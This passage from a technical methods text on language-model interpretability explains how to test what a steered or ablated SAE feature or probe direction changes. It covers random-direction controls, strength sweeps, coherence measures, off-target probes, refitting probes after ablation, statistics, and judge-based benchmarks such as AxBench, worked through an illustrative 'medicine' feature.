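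The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Ablating the features found only in the trace to the probe lowered the score by 12.03, from 41.87, and changed the next token in 25% of cases. Ablating the features found in both traces lowered the score by 38.94 and changed the next token in 67% of cases. In a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, the toxicity result was similar, but ablating the probe-only features had almost no effect on the truthfulness score.

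This is good evidence that a probe score can fall substantially without affecting the next token, but the ablated features may still affect later text. A feature that is active on the quoted abuse may not influence the word "removed" but may affect a sentence 50 tokens later, when the model returns to the subject of the message. The selection also favours this result, because features are included in the probe-only set partly because they are absent from the trace to the next token. To check whether a medicine feature affects the text, a researcher would therefore need to continue the ablated run for the full 100 tokens and examine the whole text.

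### A state that looked decodable but not steerable

In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about unused information. They trained probes on pairs of prompts that asked the same question but described the situation differently. In one pair, the model was asked to explain something to either a PhD researcher or a five-year-old. A probe distinguished the two audiences with 0.99 accuracy in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 1.00 in a 235-billion-parameter one.

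Li and colleagues then steered the models along the probe direction while the models solved mathematics problems. They scored how technical each answer was. Technical terms and long words raised the score, while analogies and phrases such as "simply put" lowered it. They concluded that steering could not change how technical the answers were, and that the models encode the audience's expertise but do not act on it during generation.

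The 30-billion-parameter model fits the first part of this conclusion. Its composite score differed by only −0.04 between steering towards the expert audience and steering away from it. In the 235-billion-parameter model, however, the difference was −0.50, a sizeable effect in the wrong direction. Adding the directions for all six properties in the study at once raised the same model's score for technical writing by 0.85, the largest change for any property and model in that experiment. That test used factual questions, and the other five directions may have caused the rise, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that steering cannot affect this property.

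The steering was also very weak. The vectors had length one, and c was only +1 or −1. In the smaller Qwen3 model that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered, activations were more than a thousand times as long. If activations in the larger models are similar in length, such a vector would barely change them. The 30-billion-parameter result also rests on only 16 questions, all about mathematics, so the answers may have had little room to become more technical. The largest model's probe accuracy at every layer is a multiple of one seventh, so its perfect accuracy may come from a tiny test set.

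The prompts provide the best evidence against the second part of the conclusion. Asking for an explanation for an expert instead of a child raised the composite score by 1.82 in the 30-billion-parameter model and by 2.95 in the 235-billion-parameter one, so both models use information about the audience. They may do so through a direction other than the probe's, or by attending to words such as "PhD" in the prompt. This leaves the narrower result that a small push along one accurate probe direction had almost no measured effect in one model.

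### BiasLens and its unchanged outputs

The hardest case to interpret is when steering activates features with the right labels but the text doesn't change. This case comes from BiasLens, a method for detecting biased associations inside a model. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. For example, BiasLens tests whether a model's representation of "food" is closer to positive or negative sentiment.

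For each concept, BiasLens trains a logistic probe at every layer, using 150 generated sentences about the concept and 150 unrelated sentences from the web. It then runs a single prompt through the model. At each layer, it adds the probe's direction in steps of length one until the probe gives the concept a probability of 99.9%. It encodes the final layer's activations with an SAE, then uses a language model to select the active features whose published descriptions relate to the concept.

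Gao and colleagues describe two cases in which this procedure had little visible effect on the output. In the first, the model already mentioned service without steering, and its output stayed similar with steering. The share of active features related to service nevertheless rose from 4.41% to 15.91%. In the second, the model mentioned music neither with nor without steering, yet the share of music-related features rose from 0% to 14.74%. (The paper gives the same 14.74% for food in its main example, where the text did change. This may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

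They interpret the two cases as evidence that steering shifted the model's internal representation towards the concept, even though the shift did not show in the text. The SAE gives this interpretation some support, because it was trained separately from the probes and its feature descriptions had nothing to do with this experiment. If the probe for music had learned only that generated sentences are tidier than web text, we would not expect it to activate features about music. The agreement between probe and SAE suggests that the probe direction is related to the concept.

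But the direct effect could produce the same numbers. BiasLens pushes the final layer too, and the SAE then encodes the activations that result from this push. Adding c·v to an activation changes the input to a feature's ReLU by

c·(e_i·v)

where e_i is the feature's encoder direction and v is the probe's. If a music feature's encoder points in a similar direction to the music probe, a large enough push will activate it. The rest of the model need not respond to the push at all. On this account, 14.74% measures how well the probe and the SAE's music features agree, together with how hard the researcher pushed.

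The unchanged text is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the service case, the text was already about service, so there was little room for an increase. In the music case, steering could have made musical words several times more likely without the model writing one. Each case is a single example, and the main bias results are also inconclusive. Across six concepts, BiasLens's scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with one measure of biased behaviour in both Gemma models, but of −0.94 with another measure in Llama 3.1. The positive correlation suggests some connection between the scores and behaviour, but six concepts are too few to establish one. Nor does the correlation show that the model used the pushes towards service and music.

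To decide between the two interpretations, a researcher could steer only a middle layer and compare the SAE features active in two versions of the final-layer activation. One version would come from the steered run, and the other would be the unsteered activation with the same vector added directly to it, so that the later layers do not process the vector. If the same music features were active in both, the vector alone would explain the result. If the steered run activated music features that the direct addition did not, the later layers must have processed the vector as something related to music. Repeating the test with random vectors of the same length, as the next section explains, would show how much of this effect any large disturbance produces.

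The researcher could also steer only while the model processes the prompt, then apply a probe to the tokens that follow, at a layer above the intervention. The researcher adds no vector at those later positions, so the direct effect there is zero. If the music score is still higher than in an unsteered run with the same tokens, attention must have carried information from the steered positions to the later ones. This would support Gao and colleagues' interpretation even if the text never mentioned music.

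Finally, the next-token probabilities would show whether steering came close to changing the text. If it raises the total probability of words such as "song" and "concert" over many prompts, the concept has begun to influence the output. If these probabilities stay the same, the score at later tokens doesn't change, and simple addition reproduces the pattern of active features, the rise from 0% to 14.74% reflects only the intervention itself.

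## Control conditions for a steering or ablation experiment

A large enough change to a model's activations in any direction alters the text it produces. A researcher who compares steered texts only with unsteered ones therefore can't tell whether the medicine feature caused a difference or whether any change of the same size would have.

### Random directions

The first control repeats the run with a random direction r in place of the feature's direction d. At the same strength c, the two added vectors have the same length, but they may still distort the activations differently, because a vector that points partly along h lengthens it and one that points partly against h shortens it. Two numbers describe the distortion:

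norm ratio = ‖h'‖ / ‖h‖

cosine = (h'·h) / (‖h'‖·‖h‖)

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen matched their random-direction control to their feature steering on both norm ratio and cosine in Qwen3-1.7B. They steered with three features at once, labelled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer and wonder, at c = −500 each. The three directions sum to a vector of length 1.91, so the combined steering vector had a length of about 955. Random directions at c = −1,000 gave a similar norm ratio (1.58, against 1.50 for the features) and the same cosine (0.64).

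The meaningless codes described earlier came from this experiment. The search for them flagged 7 of 72 completions with the three features suppressed and 6 of 2,400 under 50 random directions. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.8–18.7% and 0.11–0.54%, are far apart. The overall rate depends heavily on the choice of prompts, since four of the seven flagged completions were recipes. But the difference also appears among recipes alone, with 4 of 12 flagged when the features were suppressed and 2 of 400 under the random directions.

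The random directions also did considerable damage. They reduced the variety of words to 65% of normal, and 8.5% of their texts failed the standard check for broken text, compared with 4.2% under the three features. The features did a different kind of damage, which the share of broken texts alone would not have shown.

The model may also hardly use a random direction, so other features make a stricter comparison. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen formed five more sets of three features that were active on practical texts but unrelated to philosophy, with nearly the same combined length. None of the 360 completions contained the codes, although 8.3% to 54.2% of them were broken, depending on the set. For the medicine feature, the equivalent would be similarly active features for other subjects, such as carpentry or sport.

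Comparing conditions that distort the activations by different amounts can exaggerate the difference between their effects. At c = +500, steering with the philosophy feature alone produced philosophical words in none of 45 practical texts, while steering with all three features produced them in 32 of 36 (89%). But the three together distort the activations about as much as the single feature does at c = +1,000, where it produced such words in 25 of 45 texts (56%). Matching the distortion therefore reduces the gap from 89 percentage points to 33.

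Steering along a random direction can even shift the experiment's main outcome. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on OLMo-3.1-32B to predict whether the next event in a story would be social (one that changes relations between characters). They then had the model write 100 stories per condition while steering along the probe's direction, at strengths from 1 to 32 standard deviations of the activations along that direction. A language model labelled the events with no information about the condition.

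Compared with unsteered stories, steering toward social events at strength 16 raised their share by 17.13 percentage points, and steering away lowered it by 24.36. A random vector of the same length also lowered the share, by 6.58 points at strength 16 and 7.81 at strength 32. Measured against the random vector, the two steering effects at strength 16 were +23.70 and −17.78 points. The comparison with unsteered stories therefore overstated the effect of steering away from social events by more than a third.

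Jung and colleagues used a single random vector, so it is unclear whether disturbances in general make stories less social or whether this one just happened to do so. Distinguishing the two requires several random vectors. If the feature's vector were no different from a random one, its effect would exceed those of all K random vectors with probability 1/(K + 1), so a researcher needs at least 19 of them to reach the usual 5% level.

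Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, build the random control into a score. Their benchmark asks AI agents to find the SAE feature for a given concept in Gemma-2-9B. To test a feature, the model answers 20 instructions without steering, with the feature, and with a random vector of the same length. A language model sees the three answers in shuffled order and rates from 0 to 4 how strongly each expresses the concept. With T as the average rating,

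steering score = 100 · max(0, (T_feature − max(T_unsteered, T_random)) / 4)

If the averages were 2.4 with the feature, 0.2 without steering and 0.6 with the random vector, the score would be 45, not 55, because the rule subtracts the higher of the two control averages. When the random vector lowers the outcome, as it did for OLMo, the rule subtracts the unsteered average, so that drop doesn't inflate the feature's score. A researcher who expects a decrease should compare with the lower control average instead. The score can't go below zero, so it also doesn't show when a feature suppresses its own concept.

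The matching control for an ablation subtracts f·r at every token where the real ablation subtracts f·d. Projecting out a random direction is not an equivalent control, because a typical activation has almost no component along that direction, so the projection would change very little.

### A sweep of strengths

A single strength gives one point on a curve that may bend. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered three Qwen features at five strengths. They measured the first by the share of texts with a disclaimer and the other two by the share with a philosophical noun:

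| Feature label | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI self-disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Humans creating art | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| Metaphysical questions | 2.8% | 18.1% | 48.6% | 51.4% | 1.4% |

Testing the disclaimer feature only at −1,000 would suggest that it produces disclaimers, since suppressing it removes them, while testing it only at +1,000 would suggest that it prevents them. Neither test would reveal the contemplative voice that appears at +500. The metaphysics feature has a similar peak, but for a different reason, since 88.9% of its texts at +1,000 were broken. We can't tell from the curve alone whether the voice changed or the text broke down.

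In Gemma-2-2B, steering the disclaimer feature at c = −200 reduced the share of texts with a disclaimer from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share using the collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%. The disclaimer rate didn't change at +100 or +200, so a researcher who only amplified the feature would have missed the effect.

Running both signs also helps to separate direction from damage. Under weak steering, the change in any measurement is proportional to c, so +c and −c should have opposite effects. Damage often pushes the measurement the same way for both signs. If Δ(c) is the change from the unsteered value,

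directional part = [Δ(+c) − Δ(−c)] / 2

common part = [Δ(+c) + Δ(−c)] / 2

For OLMo at strength 16, the directional part is 20.7 points and the common part is −3.6. Jung and colleagues also piloted a larger Gemma model, Gemma-4-31B, with 30 stories per condition. At strength 8, both signs reduced the share of social events, by 11.68 and 13.88 points, which gives a directional part of 1.1 and a common part of −12.8. The language model judged 22 of the 30 stories incoherent for one sign and 29 of 30 for the other. At strengths 1 to 4, neither sign had a clear effect. No tested strength changed the events in the intended directions, even though the probe predicted the next social event about as well in Gemma as in OLMo.

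A large common part doesn't always mean damage. For the disclaimer feature at ±1,000, nearly the whole effect is common, partly because the model's way of speaking changes as the strength increases to that level. The researcher therefore has to read the texts, and a sweep should run from strengths with no measurable effect up to the first signs of breakdown.

### Coherence

The standard check for broken text flags a completion only if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word at least six times in a row, or repeats a character at least 21 times in a row. It therefore missed the recycled phrases that appeared when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified their three features together, even though the variety of words fell to about a third of normal.

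They therefore added two measures. The diversity ratio is the average type-token ratio of the steered texts divided by that of unsteered texts on the same prompts. A text counts as intact if no sequence of five words repeats and its type-token ratio is at least 0.60. The contemplative answers at +500 had a diversity ratio of 0.46, and only 12 of 96 were intact, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The 0.60 threshold came from inspecting texts, not from human ratings, and it is too strict for recipes and other lists that repeat words by design. The diversity ratio is safer for comparing different kinds of text.

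However, diversity can't replace the standard check, so a researcher needs both. With the three features together at c = −1,000, diversity was still 95% of normal, but 30.6% of texts failed the standard check.

The average negative log-probability per token under the unsteered model is a poor test of whether a text is broken. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen planned to reject texts that scored at least twice the normal level. Strings of words separated by commas scored only 1.3 times normal and passed, while the contemplative answers scored 6.8 times normal and failed. Repetition is easier to predict than a new voice, so this test tends to keep broken text and reject the change the researcher is looking for.

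In a successful experiment on Llama 3.1, for example, amplifying a feature for encyclopedic descriptions of AI made the feature's typical words appear in 50–80% of practical texts, depending on the prompt, compared with none without steering. The diversity ratio was 1.09, and 83.3% of the texts were intact.

Discarding the broken texts may leave steered and unsteered texts that are not comparable, because steering partly determines which texts break. Jung and colleagues kept every story and gave those without any events a score of zero. At strength 32, steering towards social events gave an average share of 67.1%. Restricting the comparison to the 92 random seeds that produced events in all four conditions would have raised it to 72.3%. If the conclusion depends on whether broken texts are kept, the steering strength is probably too high.

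A score for the target concept can also rise while the text gets worse. In the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, one agent chose a broad feature for property listings that steered more strongly than a narrower alternative. The broad feature broke 52.5% of the texts, compared with 32.5% for the narrower one. The benchmark reports this damage separately and does not subtract it from the steering score.

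### Off-target domains

If the medicine feature also makes texts more legal, more scientific and more formal, "medicine" is a poor label for what it changes. To check for this, the researcher scores the steered texts for other subjects, with a probe and a keyword list for each. The most informative subjects are close neighbours such as biology, ones with a similar style such as insurance, and distant ones such as sport. If every probe rises, the feature probably changes something general about the prose. If biology rises as much as medicine, the label may be too narrow. For example, Athmaram and colleagues found that steering towards law raised the odds of religion words more than those of law words.

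Some overlap between the probes is normal because medical texts contain biology, and labelled texts show how much to expect. Suppose medical texts lie 3.0 standard deviations above other texts on the medical probe and 0.6 above on the biology probe, a ratio of 0.2. In the illustrative medicine example, steering moved the medical score by 1.0, so the biology score should move by about 0.2 if the texts only became more medical. A shift of 0.8 would suggest that the feature promotes science in general. The researcher can also remove words that belong to both subjects, such as "cell", from the keyword lists.

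Jung and colleagues found large off-target effects. At strength 16, steering towards social events reduced the share of events that changed a character's thoughts or feelings by 6.97 percentage points and the share that changed the physical world by 9.76. At strength 32, the reductions were 16.09 and 24.46. An event could have several labels, so an increase in one share did not require a decrease in the others. The direction evidently changes the mix of events, so calling it a direction for social events describes only part of its effect.

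An event type's share can also change because the total number of events changes. At strength 32, the number of events per story fell from 9.12 to 6.64, which by itself would raise the share of any type whose count stayed constant. But the number of social events also rose, from 3.67 to 4.83 per story, so the smaller total explains only part of the increase in their share. For keyword counts, the same check means reporting the number of hits and the length of the texts as well as the rate.

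This control should also include unrelated tasks. The codes in Qwen's recipes appeared when the researchers suppressed features whose labels were unrelated to cooking. Tan and colleagues have their judge separately rate whether an answer still follows the instruction. One feature for Portuguese got a high steering score of 84, but the steered model wrote eleven repetitive lines when asked for a four-line poem.

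### Probes trained without the keywords

To test whether a medical probe is only a weighted keyword count, the researcher replaces every listed keyword in the probe's training texts with a neutral word of the same part of speech, such as "thing" for "scalpel", and trains a new probe on the edited texts. The researcher then makes the same replacements in the steered and unsteered texts before running them through the unmodified model.

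The listed words should be replaced, not just skipped, because attention carries information from "surgeon" to the words after it. But the replacements can reveal which texts are medical, since those texts will contain more of them. The researcher should therefore replace an equal number of ordinary words in the other texts, and replace extra ordinary words in the unsteered texts to match the number of replacements in the steered ones.

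The masked probe will usually separate the classes less well than the original, so their raw shifts aren't comparable. Dividing each probe's shift by the distance between its scores on ordinary medical and other texts makes them comparable. If the original probe moves by 1.0 out of 3.0 and the masked probe by 0.6 out of 1.8, both have moved a third of the way, and the rest of the text changed as much as the listed words did. A masked shift near zero would mean that the original probe was mostly counting those words.

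In the illustrative medicine example, the second outcome is unlikely. Steering added only 0.2 listed words per text, so to explain the whole shift of 1.0, each extra word would have to raise its text's average by five standard deviations. But the probe could still be responding to medical words that the list omits. The researcher can check by masking more and more words, for example the 50, 200 and 1,000 most typical of medical texts, and plotting the remaining shift. If the shift disappears only after 1,000 words are masked, the change is in vocabulary, but in a much broader vocabulary than the list covers.

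The reverse test keeps the word but changes the subject. One agent in the benchmark by Tan and colleagues found a feature with an activation of about 33 on sentences about cats. On test sentences the agent wrote, the activation was 44 for "Copycat killer" and 25 for "Catalytic converter". The agent concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat" and rejected it. For a medical probe, sentences about patient teachers and military operations would serve the same purpose.

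Neither test controls for document layout. Another agent chose a feature to represent clinical symptoms, but the feature was strongly active on a patient history containing no symptoms, probably because of the document's format. Only training and test texts in varied formats can rule that out.

### A new probe after ablation

Researchers often remove a probe's direction from a model's activations to test whether the model uses that information for a task. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that removing one direction usually leaves the information in place, so a drop in performance doesn't show that the model needed the information, and stable performance doesn't show that the model ignored it.

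With ŵ as the probe's direction scaled to length one, the ablation is

h' = h − (h·ŵ)·ŵ

The old probe now gives every text the same score because w·h' = 0. This follows from the formula, so it isn't evidence about the model. Training a new probe on the ablated activations is the informative test.

Jiang refitted probes after ablation in small four-layer networks of five types, including transformers. The networks learned three artificial tasks: whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones, how a series of swaps has rearranged three objects, and how many brackets are still open. For brackets in the first layer of a transformer, the probe's accuracy was 1.000 both before the ablation and after refitting. In 58 of 60 runs, the refitted probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

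This can happen when two coordinates always hold the same value, as in the example from Guo and colleagues. After the ablation removes the coordinate the old probe used, a new probe can read the same fact from the other. Performance collapses if the rest of the network uses the removed coordinate and stays the same if it uses the remaining one, so the ablation only tests whether the network depends on the removed coordinate.

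To remove the information more thoroughly, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection, a method from 2020. It fits a probe, removes its direction, fits another on what remains, and continues until no linear probe does better than chance or the budget of directions runs out. The network then runs without the whole set. The control removes a random set with the same number of dimensions. Performance loss is

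(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

Removing the full set of directions reduced performance by 78–98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, compared with at most 3.9% for random sets. Removing a single direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9% on the first two tasks, which had looked like evidence that the networks ignored the information.

The bracket task shows that removing random dimensions can also do substantial damage when the set is large. The procedure removed 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions without bringing the probe down to chance, and removing 100 random dimensions caused losses of 31% to 64%. With only 32 dimensions removed, the transformer lost 83%, compared with 4% when the 32 were random.

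In one run, a new probe was almost at chance after 23 directions had been removed, and the network still solved the task. That result would support a claim that the network doesn't need the information, although the information could have survived in a form that a linear probe can't read. The other results are strong evidence against single-direction tests, but the size of the losses is less certain. Across texts, activations usually varied tens of times as much along a probe's direction as along a random one, so ablating a random set of equal dimension may remove much less of the activation. The networks were also tiny. In two pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, probes were usually still above chance at the limit of 256 removed directions.

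After ablating the medicine feature, the researcher should train a new medical probe on the ablated activations and check whether the probe still works. It probably will, because other features also carry medical information. In that case, if the model's text doesn't change, this shows only that the model can do without the feature. If the text changes and random ablations of the same size don't change it, this shows that the feature contributes, but the model may still have other sources of medical content.

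### Statistics and choices made in advance

The text is the smallest sensible unit of observation because the tokens in a text share a subject, so 100 texts of 100 tokens provide at most 100 independent observations, not 10,000. If several texts answer the same prompt, they are not independent either. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had 96 answers to eight questions at each steering strength. For a rate of 8.3%, treating the answers as independent gave a confidence interval of 4.3–15.6%. Resampling whole questions widened it to 0.0–20.8%.

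When each prompt has one steered and one unsteered text, the analysis should use the difference within each pair. If ρ is the correlation between the two texts' measurements and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations, the average difference over n prompts has variance

(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / n

so pairing helps to the extent that the prompt determines the score. In the illustrative medicine example, a correlation of 0.5 would raise the word count's z from 1.35 to 1.9, still just short of significance. The true correlation is probably lower, because the prompts are all neutral.

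Jung and colleagues paired stories by random seed and ran a sign-flip test on the differences within pairs. If steering has no effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so they flipped the signs at random 100,000 times and counted how often the average was at least as far from zero as the real one. Because they tested two directions, they corrected the p-values with Holm's method, which compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. At strength 4, the confidence intervals for both directions excluded zero, but both corrected p-values were 0.055.

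Correcting for multiple comparisons matters more in a search over many features. With 50 features that do nothing, an uncorrected test at the 5% level will flag two or three on average. Under Holm's method, the smallest of the 50 p-values must be at most 0.001 to count as significant. A resampling test also needs enough resamples to produce p-values that small. In one side analysis, Jung and colleagues made 1,300 comparisons with 10,000 resamples each. As they point out, no result could have passed, because the smallest possible p-value was about 0.0001 and the threshold was about 0.00004.

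The researcher needs to choose the keyword list, the probe, the main steering strength and the off-target domains before seeing the steered texts. Tan and colleagues choose each new feature's strength on five separate prompts. From the strengths that give coherent answers to all five, they pick the one that most often produces the target's typical words, or the weaker one if there is a tie. They then keep that strength for the 20 test instructions. Their activation test is less strict, because the texts used to measure how selectively a feature activates also helped to validate the expert-chosen features. This may partly explain why those features score 98.9 and the best agent scores 92.9.

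A rule fixed in advance can still be a poor one. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen published their criterion for a change of voice before generating 12,000 texts from 50 features. It flagged only one feature, whose texts turned out to be strings of words separated by commas. It missed the disclaimer feature because it required a feature's typical words to become rarer, and those words appeared more often in the contemplative voice.

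## Reading the two measures together

After the controls, a measure counts as having moved if, at a strength that leaves the prose intact, it changes clearly more than it does under random directions. A text reading and a keyword count from the same texts can then give four results.

### Four possible results

| Result | Explanations still open | Next test | Strongest label so far |
|---|---|---|---|
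| Both move | A change of subject; a broader change that brings some medical words with it; a few repeated words that the probe also scores highly | Off-target probes and word lists; number of distinct listed words | "Makes text more medical", if the off-target measures stay low |
| Only the probe moves | Medical content outside the list; a neighbouring subject; a style common in medical texts | Keyword-masked probe; off-target probes; a second word list | "Moves text towards what the medical probe detects" |
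| Only the count moves | One or two promoted words; other senses of listed words; repetition | A separate count for each word; reading the hits; a held-out list | "Promotes the word 'dose'", or whichever words rose |
| Neither moves | No effect on the output; too little steering or too few texts; an effect that appears only on medical prompts; an effect on something other than subject | Stronger steering; next-token probabilities; ablation on medical prompts | "Active on medical text", with no claim about the output |

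The second row assumes a text reading. If the only probe score is an internal reading, the added vector's direct effect is another possible explanation, and the label doesn't support any conclusion about the text.

A change that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the measure stayed the same. The earlier rise from 0.5 to 0.7 words per text, with 100 texts in each group, has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.4, so the true count may not have changed or may have nearly doubled. Such a result belongs somewhere between the first two rows until the researcher has more texts.

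### The medicine feature after the controls

The first run of the illustrative medicine example can serve as a pilot. It gave a shift of 1.0 standard deviation (SD) on the medical probe and a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 listed words per text. Suppose the researcher then trains a new probe on better-matched texts and removes words like "operation" and "ward" from the list, which had produced about 0.5 false hits per text. The researcher sets the controls in advance and generates new texts from 100 new neutral prompts, using the same feature at the same strength.

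Suppose, as before, ordinary medical texts score 3.0 SD above other texts on the medical probe and 0.6 SD above on the biology probe. They score the same as other texts on the law and cooking probes. The last column of the table shows roughly what to expect if steering only made the texts more medical. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Measurement | Result | Expected for "medicine" |
|---|---|---|
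| Medical probe, text reading | +0.50 SD | +0.50 SD |
| Medical probe, random directions | +0.05 SD | about 0 |
| Medical probe trained without keywords | +0.40 SD | +0.40 SD |
| Biology probe | +0.45 SD | +0.10 SD |
| Law probe | +0.40 SD | 0 |
| Cooking probe | 0.00 SD | 0 |
| Medical words per text | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.8 |

The random directions move the medical probe by only 0.05, so the shift of 0.50 depends on the feature's direction, not just on the size of the disturbance.

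The keyword-masked probe then shows that the listed words aren't responsible for the shift. If ordinary medical texts and other texts differ by 2.4 SD on this probe, the shift of 0.40 SD is one sixth of that gap, the same fraction as on the full probe.

The off-target probes don't fit the label "medicine" as well as the earlier results do. The biology score should have risen by 0.10, but it rose by 0.45. The law score rose by 0.40 when it should not have risen at all. With 100 texts in each group, each shift has a standard error of about 0.14, so chance would not easily produce either discrepancy. The cooking score stayed at zero, so steering does not raise every probe's score.

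Medicine, biology and law have little subject matter in common, but their texts all use specialist terms, impersonal sentences and careful qualifications. If steering moves neutral text toward this style, all three scores should rise together, as they did. The medical score rose by only 0.10 more than the law score, which is less than the standard error of either. "Technical or professional prose" therefore describes the effect better than "medicine", although a small additional medical effect remains possible.

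The word count can't show which of the two labels is correct. Suppose ordinary medical texts of this length contain eight listed words. If steering had turned one text in six into an ordinary medical text, the average would have risen from 0.5 to about 1.75, which the result rules out. But if every text had moved a sixth of the way towards medical vocabulary on a logarithmic scale, the average would have risen only to 0.5 × 16^(1/6), or about 0.8. The observed 0.7 is compatible with that, and also with professional prose that contains a few more medical words.

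The results would have supported "medicine" if they had looked like the last column, with biology near +0.10 and law near zero. A larger experiment should then have found a clear rise in medical words, including words from a second list, and no rise in legal words.

The professional-prose label needs its own test, because the researcher chose it after seeing the results. One option is to train a probe to separate professional from everyday writing within each subject, such as clinical guidelines from patients' forum posts and legal commentaries from tenants' letters. If the label is right, this probe's score should rise clearly on a fresh set of steered texts. The score of a medical probe trained on patients' posts against professional texts about other subjects should hardly change, or may even fall.

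The original label may still correctly describe the input that activates the feature. The feature can be most active on case notes and drug leaflets and also make neutral text sound professional, and a useful description would state both facts. It is also worth checking whether the feature is weakly active on contracts and engineering reports, since passages chosen for the strongest activation would not include them.

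### A language model as a third measure

When the probe and the count disagree, a third measure helps most if its errors have different causes from theirs. A count misses anything not on its keyword list, and a probe can respond to any difference between its two sets of training texts. A language model judging the finished text has neither limitation, though it has others.

For the medicine feature, the judge could see one steered and one unsteered text in random order and say which is more about health and, separately, which sounds more like a professional wrote it. A shift of 0.50 SD means a random steered text outscores a random unsteered one about 64% of the time. A judge as sensitive as the probe should therefore pick the steered text in about 64 of 100 pairs, which is enough to distinguish its choices from chance. If the judge picks the steered text that often for professionalism but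 only about half the time for health, the probe has detected a real change and "medicine" is the wrong name for it. If the judge picks it about half the time on both questions, the probe may be responding to something readers wouldn't notice.

The best-known use of such a judge is a benchmark for steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, steered Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B towards 500 concepts in each of four settings, taking the concepts from published SAE feature labels. For each concept, the models answered ten ordinary instructions at 14 strengths. GPT-4o-mini then gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2: for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean,

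overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and is zero if any of the three is zero. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5.

Wu and colleagues asked the judge three separate questions because, with a single combined one, it usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction. Without the fluency score, a model could do well by producing fragments related to the concept and the instruction. They also had the judge explain its reasoning before scoring, which worked much better than asking for a score directly. They used half the instructions to choose the strength and the other half to measure the result.

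They separately tested how well each method detected a concept in existing text. The test included difficult negatives that used a related word in another sense. The averages over the four settings were:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
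| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature with the best AUROC on training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts with learned weights | 0.914 | – |

SAE features did poorly on both tests. Choosing the feature that best detected the concept greatly improved detection but not steering, and the linear probe was among the best detectors but also among the worst steering directions. The word-count classifier in the last row, which learns a weight for every word in its training texts, detected concepts nearly as well as the probe. Keyword lists may therefore be weak largely because they are short and weight every word equally. But a language model wrote the positive examples, and Wu and colleagues note that the classifier exploits statistical quirks of such text, so it might do worse on human writing.

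The overall score is useful for judging how well steering controls a model, but it can mislead about what a feature means. In a later study, a model steered with a "China" feature described Beijing when asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. The judge gave the answer 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was zero. Yet the answer is very clear evidence that the feature promotes text about China. A researcher testing a feature's label should look at the concept score and report the other two beside it.

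### Better results from selected features

That answer comes from *Steering LLMs?*, the May 2026 follow-up, which steered Gemma-2-9B again but chose the features differently. Its labels were tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each post, the study computed the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and predicted that the post had a given tag if that share exceeded a threshold. It then matched features to tags using a score that combines the precision and recall of these predictions and corrects for how common each tag is.

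The study considered only tags with at least 50 posts and features that met a minimum on the output score introduced by Arad and colleagues. From the remaining feature-tag pairs, it kept the best 50 for each forum and tested them with the AxBench judge.

For several forums, the selected features came close to LoRA's score in the original benchmark but still scored below prompting. A random sample of 100 features with their published labels scored about as poorly as before, so the improvement didn't come from an easier test.

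Part of the improvement probably came from easier labels. "Baseball" is simpler to write about than a typical automatic label such as "statements about the nature and condition of entities", and prompting improved as well. But the selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their published labels, so selection must have helped too. Removing the output-score requirement made only a modest difference. Apparently, a feature that closely follows a human topic tag can often produce the topic.

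A difference in how the two studies searched for features may explain why this seems to contradict AxBench, where choosing features by detection didn't help. Wu and colleagues started from a fixed list of concepts and had to find a feature for each one, even if no good match existed. The follow-up could choose the best pairs from many features and many tags. Its result shows that an SAE contains some features that steer well. The AxBench average describes features chosen without regard to how well they steer, so it is the better guide to what to expect from a single medicine feature taken from a label database. The follow-up's method also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well, so its success may depend on the model or the SAE.

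### Mentions, paraphrases and judges' errors

A judge that rewards every mention of a word can repeat the keyword count's mistakes. *AutoLexSteer* (September 2026) therefore instructs its judge to look for a real shift in meaning and not to reward a text merely for mentioning the target word once. In one example, the unsteered model continued "The government moved public reserves to the" with "treasury", and the aim was to make it write "bank" instead. A count of "bank" gives the same score to "bank of the river", which a simple steering vector produced, and "bank for safekeeping", which the study's own vector produced.

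It is also useful to tell the judge that a text may express the concept without using the words of its label, as the prompt in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does. A judge for the medicine feature needs both instructions, so that it ignores "a patient teacher" and recognises a medical examination described in everyday words.

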